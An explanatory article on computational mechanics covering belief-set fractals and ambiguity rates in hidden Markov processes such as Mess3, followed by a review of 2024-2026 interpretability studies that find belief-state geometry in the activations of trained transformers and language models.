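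The group used the method to study the randomness and structure that arise from measuring a series of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. It also used the method to determine when information engines, devices that use information to extract work from heat, function as intended.

### How fast the memory diverges

In one survey, Jurgens and Crutchfield calculated the entropy rates of 250,000 Mess3 models. The rates varied smoothly with α and x and were often close to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the value for a fair three-sided die, but the belief sets looked very different from one another. Statistical complexity doesn't distinguish them either, because it is infinite for a typical uncountable set.

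Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, measured how fast the statistical complexity diverges. If an observer distinguishes causal states only down to a scale ε, this complexity grows like D₁ log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The rate D₁ is the information dimension from Marzen and Crutchfield's bound, and Jurgens and Crutchfield call it the statistical complexity dimension.

To avoid counting cubes, they estimate the dimension from Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which the maps stretch or shrink small differences between beliefs. With two hidden states there is one exponent, λ, which is negative. After n symbols there are about 2^(hn) typical words, and each maps the segment of beliefs to an interval of length about 2^(−|λ|n). Specifying a belief to that precision takes about hn bits, so the dimension is h/|λ|. In the Cantor example, h is 1 bit and |λ| is log₂ 3,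 which gives the correct dimension of 0.631.

With three hidden states, differences can shrink at two rates. If |λ₁| is the slower and |λ₂| the faster, the estimate is

- h/|λ₁| if h is at most |λ₁|;
- 1 + (h − |λ₁|)/|λ₂| if h is between |λ₁| and |λ₁| + |λ₂|;
- 2 if h is larger still.

Jurgens and Crutchfield also give a three-state model whose beliefs form the Sierpinski triangle, the fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle of each remaining triangle. For this model, h is log₂ 3 and both exponents are −1, so the estimated dimension is 1.585, which is again correct.

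In Mess3, a harder test, the beliefs form a fractal with threefold symmetry when α = 0.6 and x = 0.1. The fractal never touches the corners of the triangle. Even after an endless run of squares, the observer gives state 1 a probability of only about 0.885.

If x = 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is zero, and the possible move returns every belief to the centre. The belief after the next symbol then depends only on that symbol, so there are three long-run beliefs: (α, β, β), (β, α, β) and (β, β, α). The true dimension is zero, and the estimate is also zero because the maps shrink differences infinitely fast.

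If α = 1/3, every state emits all three symbols equally often, so seeing a symbol gives the observer no information about the state. The observer's belief stays at the centre, and the true dimension is again zero. But the maps still multiply differences between beliefs by 1 − 3x, and h is log₂ 3, so the estimated dimension is 2 for x below about 0.14.

### Overlap and the ambiguity rate

The estimate is wrong at α = 1/3 because the images of the maps overlap. It assumes that different words lead to different beliefs, so that the number of beliefs grows at the entropy rate. If the images of two maps overlap, different words can lead to the same belief. At α = 1/3 all three maps are identical, so the overlap is complete.

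For α above 1/3, the three maps send the full triangle to separate regions if α/β is large enough. The threshold is (1 − 2x)/x when x is below 1/3 and x/(1 − 2x) when x is above 1/3. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.1, α/β is 3 and the threshold is 8, so the images overlap and the estimate is guaranteed only to be an upper bound. Jurgens and Crutchfield found that over much of the parameter range the overlap covers only a small part of the belief set, and as a rule of thumb they expect the error to be small there.

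They also found that for most values of α close to 1/3, the belief set is tiny but its dimension approaches 2. The dimension drops to zero only at exactly α = 1/3. It describes how the memory grows as the observer seeks ever smaller improvements in prediction, so it can be high even when the total possible improvement is slight.

*Ambiguity rate of hidden Markov processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) introduced the ambiguity rate h_a to correct for overlap. It is the uncertainty about the previous belief and the latest symbol, given only the current belief. This uncertainty can arise when two symbols have the same map, when different maps send different beliefs to the same place, or when a single map merges several beliefs. In each case, the current belief no longer distinguishes between some of the pasts that could have led to it. The process generates h bits per symbol and the observer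 forgets h_a of them, so the information needed to specify the belief grows by h − h_a bits per symbol.

In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, for example, forgetting keeps this growth at zero. At each square, the observer's belief returns to (1, 0), and the observer forgets how many triangles came before. That number has an entropy of about 2.71 bits. A quarter of the symbols are squares, so the observer forgets an average of 0.678 bits per symbol, which equals the entropy rate. If h_a is zero instead, every past leads to its own belief, and optimal prediction requires as much memory as storing the whole past.

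For two hidden states, the corrected dimension is

D₁ = (h − h_a)/|λ|.

The preprint of *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* applies this correction to a two-state, three-symbol relative of Mess3, with α = 0.5 and x = 0.25. The entropy rate is 1.5596 bits and the ambiguity rate is 0.4499 bits. Without the correction, the estimated dimension h/|λ| is about 1.38, which is impossible for a set on a line, so it is capped at 1. With the correction, the estimate is 0.9815. The true dimension could still be 1, because Jurgens and Crutchfield approximated the Blackwell measure with 400 cells, and an ambiguity rate only 0.02 bits lower would raise the estimate to 1.

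For processes with three or more hidden states, including Mess3, they conjecture that replacing h with h − h_a in the earlier estimate gives the correct dimension. The ambiguity rate is also harder to calculate in these cases, and they leave an efficient method to future work.

### Does the geometry belong to the process or the model?

A complicated belief set can come from a needlessly complicated model. In the Cantor example, a square has probability 1/2 whatever the observer believes, so the model generates only fair coin flips. This process has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, so the dimension of 0.631 describes only the model. The same is true of the Sierpinski example, which generates rolls of a fair three-sided die.

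Jurgens and Crutchfield answer this objection with a check for equivalent beliefs. If no two beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities, each long-run belief is a separate causal state and the geometry reflects real differences in prediction. Otherwise, one must compare the matching beliefs' predictions for longer words and merge the beliefs whose predictions always agree. They describe redundant states as rare and easy to detect. That seems right for models with arbitrary parameters, but the Cantor and Sierpinski examples fail the check because their symbol probabilities are constant, which is also what makes them exactly solvable.

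Even when the check succeeds, how the set of beliefs is embedded in the simplex depends on the model. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a three-state model whose beliefs all lie on one line inside the triangle, because every belief assigns equal probability to two of the states. A two-state model, the Simple Nonunifilar Source with p = 1/2 and q = 2/3, generates the same process, and its beliefs lie on a segment.

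For Mess3, the check takes one line of algebra. An observer with belief η expects the symbol that belongs to state i with probability

β + (α − β)(x + (1 − 3x)η_i).

Different beliefs therefore give different predictions unless α or x is 1/3. Except in those two cases, the possible next-symbol distributions form a scaled copy of the belief set, so the fractal is a property of the process. If α or x is 1/3, the process is a fair three-sided die, and the three beliefs at x = 1/3 merge into a single causal state.

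## Belief geometry in trained transformers, 2024 to 2026

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences. The network's internal activity formed the Mess3 fractal, the same pattern as an ideal observer's beliefs, although its training data contained only the symbols and not the hidden states or the rules.

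Paul Riechers, who developed the spectral methods with Crutchfield, co-wrote the paper. Filan (2024), in *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, interviewed Riechers and Shai about how the work began. Riechers took a class with Crutchfield at UC Davis around 2005 and later did a PhD in Crutchfield's group. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS, an AI safety training programme he joined in early 2024. Shai was a neuroscientist running experiments on rats when ChatGPT appeared and upset his assumptions about what intelligence requires.

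A mutual acquaintance, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, urged each of them to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. Both doubted it would work, because the theory describes processes that unfold in time and a transformer has no internal loop. They changed their minds after considering how a transformer's predictions develop as it reads more symbols. By September 2024 they had founded Simplex, a research organisation that studies how AI systems represent the world. The Astera Institute funds Simplex, according to Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025).

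Riechers also told Filan that people in Crutchfield's group talked about neural networks as unprincipled around 2016. This is Riechers's recollection, not a statement by Crutchfield.

### What the theory predicts

At each position in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the list into probabilities for the next symbol.

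A result by Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network, which carries only its current state forward, must keep everything in the past that matters for the future, including distinctions that don't affect the next symbol but may matter later. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so the result does not strictly apply to it. Shai and Riechers's team therefore hypothesized that a well-trained transformer holds the belief state in its residual stream. They also tested a stronger claim, that a single linear map can read the belief state from the residual stream.

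### The founding experiment

The team used Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, so the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time and emits its own symbol 85% of the time. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols.

After training, they ran every possible input through the network. For each input they recorded the residual stream after the last layer, a, and calculated the correct belief, b, with the update formula. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constant c that minimised the total squared error

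Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖².

This amounts to looking for a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activity that resembles the belief triangle. The resulting projection showed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's loss approached the theoretical minimum.

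The recovered fractal is blurred. A mean squared error of 0.0004 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02, which hides any detail much smaller than a fiftieth of the triangle. Ten symbols can also produce only finitely many beliefs, so the experiment shows the fractal's larger features but not its infinite detail. Greater precision would barely improve the network's predictions, because nearby beliefs give nearly the same ones.

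### Different beliefs, same prediction

An experiment on Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-symbol probabilities, because in this process the probabilities are a scaled copy of the beliefs. A network that stored only the probabilities would pass the same test.

The team therefore trained a second transformer on the exclusive-or process, which outputs two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Suppose one observer has seen a 0 and another has seen a 1. Both consider the next symbol a fair coin flip, but they hold different beliefs. If the next symbol is 0, the first observer expects another 0 after it with probability 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3.

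The process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs with the distances between the true beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Distances between next-symbol probabilities gave an R² of only 0.31, so the transformer had kept distinctions between beliefs that made no difference to its next prediction.

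The researchers recovered these beliefs from the residual streams of all the layers combined, but not from any single layer. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions, since it only has to represent the next-symbol probabilities. Combining layers also gives the regression more parameters to fit, and there are only 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten symbols, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the R² suggests.

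At a hackathon that Simplex co-hosted in June 2024, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require a linear representation, and the linear form found in trained transformers came from training. Any good predictor may have to encode the beliefs somehow, which would make finding them unsurprising but would not explain why a linear map can read them. At the same event, Keenan Pepper found belief geometry in recurrent networks trained on the two processes.

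### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Finding beliefs in a network doesn't show how the network calculates them. Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, whereas an attention head combines all the earlier positions at once, as a weighted sum.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum could achieve and compared it with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Their formula starts from the stationary distribution π and adds a separate correction for each symbol seen so far:

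π + Σ_s [Pr(current state | symbol s) − π].

Each correction is the change in belief that one symbol would justify by itself. In Mess3 it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each later symbol, because 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the state-to-state matrix T. The trained attention weights decayed at almost exactly this rate.

Adding separate corrections exaggerates repeated evidence. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.1, the sum gives state 1 a value of 0.79 after two squares in a row, close to the correct 0.76. But after a long run of squares, the sum reaches about 1.22, which is impossible for a probability, while the correct belief approaches 0.885. In the trained transformers, the activity after attention formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, and the MLP then transformed it into roughly the correct shape. How the MLP does this remains unclear. The formula for the attention stage also fits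 less well when α is outside 0.2 to 0.6.

If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that one head won't be enough. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head transformers did perform worse in this case. When they added a second head, the two heads divided the positive and negative corrections between them.

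This study also partly addresses the concern that regression imposes the expected shape. The fractals appeared in a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most without using the correct beliefs.

### The ideal loss at each position

Language models often predict better as they read more of a text, even though their weights don't change. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, explain this in-context learning as synchronization, in which the model infers the state of the process generating the text.

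The group's earlier formula for h(L) gives the ideal loss at each position, which falls towards the entropy rate at later positions. As the researchers trained transformers on several processes, including the Even Process and the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the loss at each position approached its ideal value.

They also trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, using a coin with a different bias for each sequence. With many possible coins, the excess loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so halving it takes twice as many flips, whereas in the Even Process it takes only two more symbols. When they tested the networks on a fair coin, the loss rose at first because the first few flips made the coin look biased.

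These results confirm how well the networks predict but give little evidence of what they represent. Any network that reached the ideal loss would produce the same curves, whether or not a linear map could recover its belief states.

### Processes with no finite hidden Markov model

Some processes have no finite hidden Markov model but have a finite description if its matrices may contain negative numbers. The update formula still works, but the resulting "belief" is no longer a list of probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested two such processes. A single quantum bit can generate the first, the Bloch Walk. No finite quantum system can generate the second, the Moon process, but three dimensions are enough to describe it.

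The researchers trained transformers and several types of recurrent network on both processes. A linear map from the networks' activity reproduced the relationships between the generalised beliefs with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For comparison, they tried to recover beliefs from classical models that remember only the last three symbols, which gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process.

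The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the most compact model. The classical comparison is weak because a three-symbol model treats any two different three-symbol pasts as completely unrelated, no matter how similar their predictions are. The stronger evidence is that networks with very different designs developed the same geometry, while untrained networks fitted it poorly.

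### Processes made of parts

The belief simplex for realistic data would have far more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way around this problem. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol with 432 possible values. They trained the transformer on these symbols without labels for their parts.

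Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional description, so a joint belief about them needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, whereas the joint form was expected to need 135. A larger network with room for the full joint belief gave similar results.

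The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. This links the beliefs about the five processes, so keeping those beliefs separate makes predictions worse. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first and expanded to more only later. The researchers interpret this as a built-in tendency to separate the world into parts.

A simpler explanation may be that the network tracks only next-symbol probabilities. A transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of probabilities, and for independent processes these logarithms add, so such a network would need at most 12 dimensions. The experiment can't rule this out because, in these processes, the next-symbol probabilities determine the beliefs.

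In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended the idea to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out uncorrelated, they stay separate. A linear map recovered both sets of beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs by replacing its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. Its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The replacement worked less well for some other processes. Two of the four authors also worked on the factoring paper, so this is not an independent replication.

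### Tests on language models

All these networks learned from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, instead used six openly available language models already trained on text. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A language model had to infer the process's rules and current state from the letters alone.

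The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. At that point, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a model that uses only the last three to five letters. Even so, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the language models' activity. The best R² for each combination of language model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99.

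Those scores overstate the evidence. The researchers also used simpler sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, and for most types of process they could still recover beliefs surprisingly well. Activity that encodes a few recent letters contains much of the information in a belief. The advantage of the full sequences over the simpler ones is stronger evidence. It appeared in most cases and tended to be larger where the theory predicted a larger one.

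For Mess3, the test again could not distinguish beliefs from next-symbol probabilities. In two families of processes designed to separate them, the activity contained more information about the beliefs than the exact next-symbol probabilities did.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the language models' internal activity to represent a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted accordingly. But changing a belief usually also changes the next-symbol probabilities, and that change alone could explain the shift. They found signs that the rest of the belief affects later layers, but could not establish whether it affects predictions of symbols further ahead.

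Every experiment so far required the researchers to know the process that generated the data, so that they could calculate the correct beliefs. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. Shai and colleagues argued in 2024 that a minimal model still provides a natural set of beliefs to look for, but nobody knows that model for ordinary text.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief-like shapes in language models, where the process that generates the data is unknown. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method groups related features and checks whether the activity in each group forms a simplex. Such a shape can arise by accident when several features cover neighbouring regions, so the study also tests whether position in the simplex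 helps to predict the model's behaviour and whether changing that position alters it. Only one group of features passed both tests. The evidence for that group is still less specific than in the Mess3 experiments, where the theory predicted the exact position of every belief in advance.
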